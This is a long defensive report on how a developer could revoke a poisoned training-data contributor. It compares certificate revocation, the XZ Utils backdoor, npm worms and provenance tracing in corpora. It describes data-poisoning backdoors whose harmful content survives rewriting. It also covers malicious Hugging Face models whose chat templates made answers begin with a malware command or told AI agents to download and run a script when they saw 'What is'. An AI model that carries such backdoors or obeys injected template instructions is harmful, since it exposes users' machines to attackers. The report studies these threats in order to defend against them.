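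The shutdown itself showed how useful expiry can be. Let's Encrypt first stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates, which Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, placed in early May. It then waited for every older certificate to expire, so that no certificate still in use pointed to the service when it closed. Other authorities have moved more slowly. Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) announced that the removal of its OCSP support would be delayed to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time.

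Browsers can now store revocation lists themselves. Larisch and colleagues (2017) designed CRLite, which compresses all known revocations into a file small enough to send to every browser. Its first filter, a compact data structure, matches every revoked certificate but also flags some good ones by mistake. A second filter records those mistakes, a third corrects the second's errors, and so on until none remain. This works because public logs list nearly all certificates, so the designers can test the filters against every logged certificate in advance.

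Mozilla introduced a version of CRLite in desktop Firefox in 2025, with downloads averaging about 300 kilobytes a day. The browser checks certificates on the user's computer, so the check doesn't reveal which sites the user visits, and an attacker gains nothing by blocking a request during the visit. An attacker who blocked the daily updates for long enough could still keep a browser from receiving new revocations.

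The other change is to make certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days. It fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt plans to move ahead of this schedule, with 45-day certificates from May 2026 (de Wet, *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*).

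If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, on average half of that life remains. With a 398-day certificate, the thief can use the key for about 199 days if nobody checks for revocation. With a 47-day certificate, this falls to about 24 days if the website changes its key at each renewal. For certificates that last a week or less, the industry's rules no longer require any means of revocation.

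Expiry ends trust in a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft, and it works in every browser with a correct clock. But honest websites must renew their certificates often, and a site that fails to renew on time goes out of service just as a revoked one would. This is tolerable only because software can renew certificates automatically.

### Removing a whole authority

A certificate authority can itself be compromised. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the Google certificate. It found them in DigiNotar's OCSP records, which are also a privacy risk because they show which addresses checked which certificates.

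DigiNotar could not revoke all the fraudulent certificates because its records of them were incomplete. Its OCSP service worked from a list of known bad certificates and reported anything else as good, including certificates that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. Browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar entirely from their lists of trusted authorities. This also cut off its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

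Google's removal of Entrust in 2024 was much gentler. Google said Entrust had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and failed to make the improvements it had promised, but there had been no comparable break-in. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates but continued to accept any that a public log had recorded by 11 November 2024. Existing customers could keep using their certificates until they expired and find another supplier in the meantime.

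The public log is essential here because an authority can write any date on a certificate. WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get around an earlier industry deadline. A log that someone else runs adds its own signed timestamp, so Entrust could not have passed off a new certificate as an old one.

The two cases needed different treatment because the older certificates carried different risks. Google had no particular reason to think Entrust's existing certificates were false. But an intruder had issued some of DigiNotar's, and a cut-off date would have left those valid along with the genuine ones.

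### What carries over to training data

Recording that X is untrusted has no effect unless the software that assembles the next corpus checks every source against the list of untrusted sources and rejects any that are on it. If the lookup fails, the software should leave out that source's documents until a lookup succeeds. This hard-fail policy would cause much less trouble here than in a browser, since nobody is waiting for a page to load and a corpus can do without a few documents. The developer could also keep the whole list on its own computers, as Firefox does, instead of asking an outside service about each source.

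Expiry could work for sources too. A developer might approve a website for six months and then stop collecting from it until someone had checked a fresh sample. This would catch some of the many sources that change hands or decline in quality without anyone reporting it, but the checks would be expensive. Software can renew a certificate in seconds by confirming that the applicant controls the domain, whereas there is no comparably cheap test of whether a website has started to publish poisoned data. Frequent expiry is therefore more practical for a few hundred data suppliers than for millions of domains.

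A cut-off date would suit a source that was honest until a known event. Suppose a criminal buys a respected website in June and begins to add poisoned pages. The developer can reject everything collected from June onwards and keep the original owner's earlier work. The date must come from the developer's own collection record or an independent archive, because the criminal can put any date on a page. The collection time that ETSI recommends recording would be enough. X is more like DigiNotar. X planted the poison itself, nobody knows when it started, and no date separates its safe documents from the rest.

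Browser makers had to reject every certificate DigiNotar had issued because its records were incomplete. A developer with only coarse provenance records would be in the same position.

The analogy no longer holds once a model has been trained. A browser checks a site's certificate at each new connection, so a revocation that reaches the browser takes effect on the next visit. It can't recover a password that an attacker has already stolen, but it stops the attacker from using the same certificate to steal another. Training on a document adjusts a model's parameters, and the model doesn't process the document again when it answers a user, so the developer has no later check at which to refuse it.

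## How do package registries deal with a malicious contributor?

Installed software is a closer precedent for a trained model than a web certificate, because people keep using installed software without checking whether anyone still trusts it. Much of this software comes from package registries, public collections of reusable components. npm supplies packages for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, and PyPI supplies them for Python, which most AI researchers use.

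Anyone can open an account on a package registry and publish packages, each with a name and numbered versions. Many packages depend on others, so a single command can install the work of hundreds of strangers. If one of those strangers is malicious, the registry can quickly stop new installations of their packages, but it can do little about the copies people already have.

### The registry's tools

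| Tool | Effect on new installations | Effect on people who already have the package |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The registry stops supplying the version | Their copies keep running |
| Yanking (marking a version as withdrawn) | Installers skip the version unless a project asks for exactly that one | They keep it and can download it again |
| Quarantine | Nobody can install the package while administrators investigate | Their copies keep running |
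| Account suspension | The account can't publish anything more | None |
| Public advisory | Security tools can warn about the version or block it | The same tools can find installed copies |
| Lock file (a project's list of exact versions) | The installer fetches only the listed versions | They stay on the listed version, good or bad |
| Signed build statement | Users can check which source code and build service produced the version | They can check where their copy came from |

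PyPI uses yanking rather than removal for versions with ordinary faults, because sudden removal can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line npm package, and thousands of projects that depended on it stopped building. npm's nearest equivalent to yanking is deprecation, which only displays a warning. Registries remove malicious code because neither measure is strong enough for it.

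A lock file can protect a project from a malicious release or keep the project on it, depending on when someone last updated the file. Suppose a project's lock file lists version 1.2 of a package and an attacker publishes a malicious version 1.3. The project stays on 1.2 until someone updates the lock file. If someone updates it to 1.3 before the registry removes that version, the project stays on 1.3 until someone changes the file again.

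Only the advisory is designed to alert people who already have the package, and it works only if they run a tool that checks their software against published advisories.

### XZ Utils: a contributor who earned trust first

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Its developers publish releases themselves, and distributions such as Debian package them. Lasse Collin had maintained the project for years as an unpaid hobby when someone using the name Jia Tan began to help.

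*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first contribution to October 2021. That contribution and the ones that followed were harmless. In 2022 other accounts began to complain that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Their email addresses appeared almost nowhere else on the internet, so the accounts were probably fakes created to pressure him. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly.

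The attack began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added malicious code to the project, disguised as compressed test files. The next day they published version 5.6.0. The instructions that activated the hidden code were only in the downloadable release, so people reading the public source code would not have seen them. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on affected systems over the internet without logging in. Jia Tan then pressed Fedora and Ubuntu, two other Linux distributions, to adopt the new versions.

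Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor by chance when he noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much computing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he showed a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and the public a day later, nearly five weeks after the release of xz 5.6.0. Few distributions had adopted the bad versions by then, mostly in pre-release systems. Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, reported that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected.

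### What happened to Jia Tan's earlier work

Everyone agreed on removing versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It was much less clear what to do about two years of apparently honest work by the same person, and different projects went back to different points:

- Debian returned to 5.4.5 on 28 March. Jia Tan had also produced that release, and in Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further* a developer called the move an emergency measure, since nobody could yet rule out earlier tampering.
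- Gentoo, another distribution, chose 5.4.2, the last release in that series that Collin had packaged himself.
- OpenCSW, which packages software for the Solaris operating system, went back to 5.2.9. Its packager, idogan23 (2024), described this as "the last release before Jia Tan appeared".
- Liguori (2024), writing on a security mailing list, would not have trusted anything from the project's website, because he believed the attacker could have altered old releases too.

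Liguori's fear was reasonable that day but turned out to be wrong. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's own account of the incident, explains that Jia Tan had access only to what the project hosted on GitHub, not to the main website. GitHub suspended both Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April.

Collin then reviewed Jia Tan's work change by change. The forum thread *Tar Trap Caught* puts the total at more than 700 changes. His notes on the Tukaani website mark most of them as OK, and he kept many of these, sometimes with corrections. He also found a stray full stop that had disabled a security feature unrelated to the main backdoor. Jia Tan's releases before 5.6.0 were clean, so Debian's emergency choice had been safe.

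Collin published a first draft of the review on 15 April and the finished version on 29 May, along with clean releases. Debian adopted one of these releases on 15 June, 79 days after its emergency return to 5.4.5. Collin left the malicious files in the project's public history, where they are harmless without the instructions that activated them. Removing them would have meant dropping eight changes, or about 1% of Jia Tan's work. Like Contributor X, Jia Tan would have passed the 5% check in China's standard.

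Other projects needed less evidence to undo small changes. Jia Tan had altered libarchive, a program for handling compressed files, so that it stopped filtering certain characters out of error messages. According to Ormandy (2024), the change seemed minor, but libarchive's developers reversed it once they knew who had made it. Little depended on the change, so reversing it by mistake would have done almost no harm.

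The XZ response is the closest precedent for revoking X. Distributions first stopped using the suspect releases, then Collin reviewed the contributor's work and kept what passed. He could do this because the project's records listed who had made each change and he knew the code well enough to judge what each change did. Few developers of training corpora have such records or know their data that well.

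A corpus is easier to clean than a software package in one respect, because documents don't depend on each other the way code does. Later code in XZ built on Jia Tan's earlier code, so removing all of it would have damaged the program. An AI developer could usually leave all of X's work out of the next corpus and skip the review.

### Worms that spread through honest contributors

A registry may also have to withdraw packages from honest authors whose accounts have been hijacked. Shai-Hulud, the first worm (a self-spreading program) to travel widely through npm, hijacked accounts in September 2025. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found a token that could publish to npm, it inserted itself into that person's packages and released new versions. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages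 within about a week of learning of the attack.

Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks had become ordinary by 2026. One of the most far-reaching was a worm called ChainDrop, which started on 4 August when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a small data-storage package (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). By the next day it had infected more than 430 packages. The two billion in the headline refers to the packages' normal monthly installs, not infected installations.

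Reports differ on how many packages the worm affected. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news item based on findings by the security company StepSecurity, gives 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count. Muncaster's report has no removal times, but even a short delay matters because people and automated systems download keyv 127 million times a week, or about 750,000 times an hour, though lock files would have kept many of them on older, safe versions.

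The infected versions had valid signed build statements, but these did not guarantee safety, just as signatures on training data do not. The statements were accurate because the attackers had put their files into the official source code and let the official build service produce the release.

The maintainers of the infected packages were victims, so there was no reason to distrust their earlier versions. The registry could remove only the releases made after the hijacking.

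Muncaster reports that the security company Wiz advised people who had installed an infected version to rebuild affected computers and replace any passwords and tokens that the worm might have stolen. CERT-SE's *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), an advisory from Sweden's national computer-security team, also told organisations to avoid installing or updating npm packages until the packages' owners had confirmed that their releases were clean.

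Registries also miss attacks, including ones they have seen before. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a month after ChainDrop, researchers found a known Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases that had got past npm's malware scanning. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a slower attack, in which the attackers had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

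### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a registry for AI models and datasets. On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 of its public model repositories and found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a model several times. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) traced the models to two accounts.

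One account uploaded two models with a Windows program added to the end of each file. The program lets someone control a computer remotely, but software that runs models ignores this part of the file, so at first nothing happened. Days later, the account changed the models' chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before the model reads it. The new template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program.

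The other three models targeted AI agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the models' template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script when it encountered the common phrase "What is".

All five models were still online on 27 November, but Hugging Face had disabled them by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen found an exact copy of one still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face could not remove that copy or the files already on users' computers.

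The harmful parts were in the template and at the end of the file, outside the weights (the model's parameters), and these attacks did not involve poisoned training data. Düzgün's free cleaning tool can therefore rebuild a safe file without changing the weights. If an attacker had trained the same behaviour into the model, it would be in the weights, with no separate part to remove.

Suspending an account may also achieve little when the attacker can return under another name. In a separate case on 24 November, an account that had published a malicious model came back under a new name five hours later, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved.

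### Lists of approved contributors

Some open-source projects now decide in advance who may contribute. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released a tool for this called Vouch in February 2026, after strangers submitted large amounts of poor, AI-generated code to projects. According to his description, quoted in *7th February 2026* (Willison, 2026), people whom nobody has vouched for can't contribute, and a project can "denounce" very bad users to block them. Each project sets its own standards.

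Vouch keeps its decisions in a plain text file, so one project can use another's list. The It's FOSS article *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes this as a way to check whether someone already has a good reputation elsewhere. In *Show HN*, a programmer called rosslazer presented an index that combines these lists into a score for each person and gives more weight to vouches from popular projects.

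There is little evidence of projects using Vouch. Hashimoto's own project Ghostty, a program for typing commands, uses it. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, had recorded 3,024 GitHub stars for Vouch by mid-February, but a star is only a bookmark and doesn't mean that someone has adopted the tool.

An approved list, unlike a list of banned people, still blocks someone who returns under a new name, because the new name isn't on it. But Vouch would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, who had won the trust of the person who would have done the vouching. Vouch also affects only future contributions, so a project that denounces someone must still decide what to do about the code it has already accepted.

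For training data, such a list has the same limits as a web of trust. It could work for hired annotators but would exclude nearly all of the open web.

### Which advantages does a trained model keep?

Registries can withdraw a package effectively because it has a name and version number, another version can usually replace it, and the registry can list the packages that depend on it. An AI developer can get most of these advantages for a document in a training corpus by giving it an identifier, saving the collected version, and listing every model trained on it. Leaving the document out of the next corpus is even easier than replacing a package, because nothing stops working.

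Most of this is lost inside the trained model. Training on one document makes small changes to a huge number of weights, and later documents change the same weights again. A name in the developer's records therefore doesn't correspond to any particular part of the model that could be removed and replaced with a clean version.

Developers save checkpoints, copies of the model at different points in training, which are something like earlier versions. They could in principle go back to one from before the poison. But developers normally shuffle their documents. In the example corpus of 100 million documents, the first of X's 10,000 would on average turn up after only about 10,000 documents, or 0.01% of the way through, so a checkpoint saved before training reached any of X's work would have learned almost nothing.

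The Russian report on ChainDrop counts 1,703 packages that depend on keyv, and the owners of those packages could each check which version they used. A developer with good records could similarly find every model trained on X's documents, but the records would not show which of a model's answers depend on the documents.

Training on a document is more like running an infected package than storing one. Deleting a ChainDrop package after it has run doesn't recover the passwords it stole or remove what it left on the computer, so Wiz advised people to rebuild their machines. After the XZ attack, Debian also rebuilt the computers it uses to produce packages as a precaution. The equivalent for a model is to retrain it without the revoked documents.

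## Can a training document be traced to its contributor?

A developer can usually trace a document to a web address but not to a person. Records in today's open corpora show where a page came from and when a crawler collected it, but rarely who wrote it. The original page or code repository often has more information, so the developer can sometimes identify the author there.

### Which unit should carry the score?

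| Unit | Cost of a new identity | Contributors behind one unit | What usually survives collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain | About $10 a year | One to hundreds of thousands | Page address and crawl date |
| Account on a website | Usually nothing | Usually one | Nothing, or a username left in the text |
| Code author | Nothing | One | Repository name and file path, but not the author |
| Dataset uploader | Nothing | One to millions | The dataset's name, if the developer notes it |
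| Paid annotator | A new job application, often with identity and payment checks | Usually one | A worker number, if the contractor supplies it |
| Licensed publisher | A real business with text worth buying | Dozens to thousands of writers | The contract, and often a byline |

The costs are approximate. Open corpora document only the first four kinds of source, so the last two rows describe what a contract would normally provide.

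Most identifiers that point to one person can be replaced for free. Someone who loses an account can open another in minutes. Paid annotators are the main exception, because they would have some trouble returning under a new name. A domain costs slightly more to replace than an account, but it may hold many people's work, as Wikipedia's does. A publisher is hard to impersonate, but the developer depends on it to identify which of its writers was responsible.

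Domains also change owners. Graf and colleagues describe earlier work on poisoning datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets still listed. The buyer would also get any good reputation the domain had earned. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a language model from the research institute Ai2, the web pages in Dolma 3 come from 104 crawls ending in December 2024. Some pages date from 2013, so the pages under one domain may come from several successive owners.

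### Code has better records

The Stack v2 is a large collection of public code, mostly from GitHub. The open research project BigCode used it to train the StarCoder 2 code-writing models. Dolma 3 takes its code from Hugging Face's *stack edu*, a filtered version of The Stack v2 that lists each file's repository name and path but has no author field.

A repository's name begins with its owner's username, so the developer can identify the owner but not the other people who changed the code. A record of the repository name alone would have listed Jia Tan's malicious files under the XZ Utils project, together with everything Lasse Collin had written.

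The change history would separate the two, but the datasets omit it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the team took only the latest version of each repository. The Stack v3, released in July 2026, also contains a single snapshot of each repository, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

A developer who wants the history has to find it elsewhere, and the original may have disappeared. For the first version of The Stack, the team compiled the names of 220.9 million active repositories. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* reports that 137.4 million were still publicly available, so about 38% disappeared before the team could download them. An attacker could also delete a repository after a crawler had copied it.

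Public archives reduce this risk. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) describes the largest, which held the histories of more than 180 million projects by February 2023. But even a complete history gives only the name each author chose, because Git, the program most projects use to record changes, accepts any name and email address.

### Following one comment through the pipeline

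Suppose Contributor X posts a poisoned comment under the name "quietfox" below an article on a programming blog. The crawler saves the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page. The HTML usually includes the username and marks where the comment begins and ends. The blog's owner may also have X's email address, but the crawler never receives it.

Extraction software turns a web page into plain text, with the article and its comments in one document. In a test by Graf and colleagues, the extracted text included the username from a planted comment, but nothing marked it as a name. A preview of Dolma 3 records on Hugging Face shows the page address, the crawl date, a count of exact copies and various quality scores. One of these records opens with a reader's reply to a programming article, and the format has no field for the reader's name.

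This loss is often reversible. Ai2 (2023) explained that users of the first version of Dolma could recover a document's original HTML by matching its identifier to Common Crawl's files. The address and date in a Dolma 3 record should allow a similar search. The developer could then find "quietfox" on the page and look for the same name elsewhere, though other people may also use that name.

The next step, removing duplicates, can attach the comment to the wrong website. Ai2 started with 38.7 billion web documents and removed 67% of them as exact copies. It then removed 23% of the remainder as near-copies, keeping the most recently crawled document in each group. If another site had republished the whole blog page and the crawler visited that site later, this rule would keep the copy and discard the blog's version. The developer would then trace the poison to a website where X had never posted.

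The earliest crawl date is a better clue to where a text first appeared, so keeping the latest near-copy discards useful evidence. The preview shows how many exact copies there were but not their addresses.

When several repositories contained the same file, the first version of The Stack displayed only the one that came first alphabetically. Among near-copies, the second version preferred those from repositories with more stars and forks, GitHub's measures of popularity. If a popular project copied a contributor's file, the dataset could record that project as the source.

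Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a better solution. The full version of the dataset stores each unique file with a list of every repository that contains it. It also keeps near-copies and gives each group of them a number. A developer could do the same for web pages by removing duplicate text but keeping every address, since addresses take up little space compared with the text.

Ai2 itself collected only part of Dolma 3. Its *Dolma 3 Pool* directs users to other datasets for the code, mathematics pages, arXiv papers and encyclopedia articles. The arXiv papers had already passed through two other collections, RedPajama and Proof-Pile-2. If any of these collections drops a field, later developers can't recover it from the dataset they received.

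Mixing can also create extra copies. The mathematics pages came from Common Crawl, so the same page could enter the corpus by two routes. Ai2 also repeats some material on purpose. Its code collection contains 137 billion tokens, but the final training mix includes 409 billion tokens of code, so the model trains on each file about three times on average. To revoke X, a developer has to find every copy.

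**Rewriting.** Some developers then rewrite the text with a language model. In Graf and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia, and about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

When a model rewrites a document, the original wording often doesn't survive, so a search for the contributor's exact sentences may find nothing. The developer can keep the rewritten version traceable by storing the original document's identifier with it. This is easy during rewriting but very hard afterwards. If the model combines several pages into one, the developer needs to store all their identifiers.

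When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, however, the harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0% of documents, while the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A rewritten document could still teach a model something harmful, but a developer searching for the known trigger would usually miss it.

Xue's prototype can carry an author's name through the final packing step, but only if the name has survived all the earlier ones.

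### When a website hosts a stranger's text

If a developer scores whole domains, a poisoned comment on a blog lowers the blog's score rather than the commenter's. Suppose a commenter posts 250 poisoned comments, one on each of 250 websites, and each website has 1,000 pages in the corpus. Revoking all the domains would remove 250,000 documents to get rid of the 250 that contain the comments.

Scoring accounts would be fairer, but many websites don't require them. Graf and colleagues list about 373,000 pages with comments, 23% of which let people post without an account. WordPress, the most common system, appeared on 85% of the pages. The researchers installed it on their own computers with settings that allowed anonymous comments, and all three automated posting methods they tried worked.

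A developer could instead treat a site's own articles and its visitors' comments as two separate sources. The blog would keep its good score, while its comments would have a lower one or stay out of the corpus. The extraction software must identify comments before it discards the HTML. Graf and colleagues suggest this approach, as well as comparing successive crawls of a page to flag newly added comments. Excluding visitors' text would be a poor rule for forums, where visitors write nearly everything of value.

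Advertisements are another kind of outside text on a website, but they seem to pose little risk here. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Scripts normally load advertisements when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

Even when a site requires accounts, a developer may remove the usernames to protect privacy. The StarCoder 2 team replaced usernames in GitHub discussions and Stack Overflow answers with numbers. The numbering restarts in each conversation, so nobody can use it to find the same person's other posts. A developer who wanted both privacy and traceability could give each person one permanent code, keep it out of the training text, and store the key to the codes separately.

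### What signatures can and cannot show

Stokes and colleagues propose cryptographic records for datasets, software and models. Their system uses hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash.

The creator of a dataset calculates the dataset's hash and puts it in a manifest, a small file that also holds details such as an identifier and a copyright notice. The creator then signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the creator, much as it does for a website. Before training, the developer checks the signature, recalculates the hash from the data it received, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If they differ, the data has changed since the creator signed the manifest.

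The creator of a large dataset can hash each chunk separately, which lets the developer see which part has changed. When a new dataset or model is made from existing ones, its manifest points back to their manifests. The same method could connect a rewritten document to the original page. A dishonest signer could set their computer's clock to any date, so the system can also enter manifests in a public ledger that preserves their order of publication.

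A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed these exact bytes, not that the text is harmless or that the signer wrote it. If Ai2 signed all of Dolma 3, the signature would trace the corpus to Ai2, but it would not trace a comment in the corpus to the person who wrote it. The commenter would have to sign the comment, and almost nobody signs what they post on the web.

A website's encrypted connection shows the crawler which site it has reached, but it leaves no signature on the page that someone else could check later. Anyone who uses an archived page therefore has to trust the archive's record of where it came from.

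Practice in open corpora lags behind official advice. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners published joint guidance on AI data security that recommends signing original datasets and having each person who revises the data sign their changes. The records in Dolma 3 and The Stack v3 contain hashes, but their documented fields don't include signatures. The Stack v3 uses SHA-1 hashes, which work well for finding duplicates but are weak evidence against an attacker, who can create two different files with the same hash. Stokes and colleagues use SHA-2, a newer and stronger family of hashes.

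Metadata standards help keep records attached to the data they describe. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a common format for describing a dataset's creator, licence and files. C2PA, a standard for signed histories of media, grew out of the same projects that Stokes and colleagues drew on. Developers generally use these standards to describe whole datasets or media files, and those descriptions don't identify who wrote one comment among billions of documents.

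Developers who keep signed records for years must also be able to replace the cryptography used to sign them. In "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

### How much text could carry a contributor's identity?

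The composition of Dolma 3's final training mix, as published in *Olmo 3*, allows a rough estimate.

| Material | Share of tokens | Best available identity |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, including mathematics pages | 78.7% | Page address |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | Author names in the text, mostly unverified |
| GitHub code | 6.9% | Repository owner, and authors in the change history |
| arXiv papers | 0.9% | Named authors and a submitting account |
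| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | Accounts or internet addresses in the edit history |

The last three rows add up to about 8% of the text. A developer could in principle trace most of these documents to accounts or named authors by looking up the original records. Including the academic PDFs raises the figure to about 21%, but anyone can upload a PDF with a false name on it.

The true figure is somewhat higher than 8%, because some websites have only one author, so the domain alone identifies that person's work. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the corpus comes from such sites. The estimate also leaves out post-training data, where a developer can require the people it hires to identify themselves.

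A specialised corpus can be much easier to trace to its contributors. About 97% of the unique text for the largest StarCoder 2 model came from GitHub, Stack Overflow, Kaggle, arXiv and Wikipedia, all of which keep some public record of their contributors. For a general model like Olmo 3, a trust scheme for pretraining data would have to rely mainly on domains.

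## How can a contributor's trust score be calculated?

Developers already score web pages and domains, but mostly for popularity or quality rather than honesty. Researchers have proposed better evidence for a trust score: how a model changes when a source's data is left out, how closely that data matches a trusted sample, how the source has behaved before, and which documents led a model to misbehave.

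A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged is the hardest case for any score. Comparing models or datasets will usually miss it. Spot checks catch it only if the reviewer recognises the poisoned data, and tracing can begin only after someone has seen the model misbehave.

### Scores already in use

OpenAI used a very simple score to select training data for GPT-2, the language model it released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes training the model on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI took the links from every Reddit post up to December 2017 with a score of 3 or more. A Reddit score is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, so a few users' upvotes could qualify a page. The score also applied to the Reddit post, not to the page's author.

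Many developers also use URL blocklists to exclude certain addresses, usually because the sites host pornography, spam or malware. Any site not on the list passes, so Contributor X's website would pass until someone discovered the poison and reported it.

Links between websites provide a more detailed score. Common Crawl publishes harmonic centrality scores, which measure how close a domain is to all the others. Each other domain adds 1/d to the score, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from it. A domain that links directly to the site adds 1, and one that is two links away adds a half. The link graph for May to July 2026 covers 118.0 million domains and 2.8 billion links (Common Crawl, 2026). According to a Mozilla report summarised by metehanai in *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, Common Crawl visits high-scoring domains more often, so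 the score already affects training data.

Well-linked sites are not necessarily the best training data. In *Hubs or Fringes?*, Badoni, Chen and Wang trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text chosen in different ways. Choosing the sites that scored highest on a measure similar to PageRank, Google's original ranking method, worked no better than choosing at random. An equal mix of central and peripheral sites, ranked by a different link measure, raised average accuracy on 23 tests from 39.8% to 41.4%. Peripheral sites helped most with factual knowledge and common sense. A developer who kept only well-linked sites would therefore lose useful text and still not know whether the remaining sites were honest.

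### Leaving out one source at a time

If a source is harmful, a model trained without it should do better. Baracaldo and colleagues turned this idea into two algorithms. One is for a developer who has a trusted reference set, a small body of checked data:

1. Group the unchecked data by source.
2. Train one model on all of it and another on everything except source A.
3. Test both models on the reference set.
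4. If the model without A does better, discard A's data permanently.
5. Repeat for the next source.

The other algorithm needs no checked data. The developer sets aside a random half of each source's data for testing and trains on the rest. When judging source A, the developer removes A's data from the test half too, so that A doesn't influence its own assessment.

In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues trained a classifier to sort numbers into two groups, with the true dividing line at 0. Poisoned examples from one source moved the model's line to 2.84, and removing them from the training data moved it back to −0.20. But while the source's poison remained in the test data, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the better model's predictions didn't match the poisoned labels, so the algorithm would have kept the source. With the poison out of the test data as well, accuracy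 rose from 82% to 93%, and the algorithm detected the poison.

The method requires retraining the model once per source. This is practical for a small classifier that learns from a dozen devices, but a language-model developer with 1,000 data suppliers would need 1,000 pretraining runs. The developer could train much smaller models instead. Badoni and colleagues describe an earlier project that trained 512 models of 50 million parameters each to choose a mix of web topics. However, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment grew stronger with model size, so a small model might never learn the behaviour the developer is looking for.

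The filter can also discard honest sources. In one test by Baracaldo and colleagues, each device supplied 50 data points and attackers controlled 10% of the devices. Accuracy was 83.4% with the filter and 85.8% with no defence.

Backdoors are a more basic problem, because Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that the attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. In the agent experiment, the poisoned model did as well as the clean one on standard tests, so the algorithm would have kept the poisoned data. The tests would detect the backdoor only if they included its trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

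### Comparing sources with trusted data

A cheaper approach is to measure how much each source differs from the trusted reference set and give less weight to the ones that differ most. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, choose the weights that make this total as small as possible:

(α₁d₁ + … + α_N d_N) + λ × √(α₁²/m₁ + … + α_N²/m_N)

- N is the number of sources.
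- αᵢ is the weight of source i in training. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1.
- dᵢ is the discrepancy between source i and the reference set. For any given model, the developer can compare its average error on the source with its average error on the reference set. The discrepancy is the largest such gap for any model the developer might train.
- mᵢ is the number of examples from source i.
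- λ is a positive number that controls how widely to spread the weight. The developer picks the value that works best on the reference set.

The first part of the total is small when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The second part is small when the developer uses many examples, which makes the result less dependent on chance.

Suppose sources A, B and C each supply 10,000 documents, with discrepancies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and λ is 50. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

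| Weights for A, B and C | Discrepancy part | Spread part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| One third each | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.589 |
| 57%, 43%, 0% | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0.500 |

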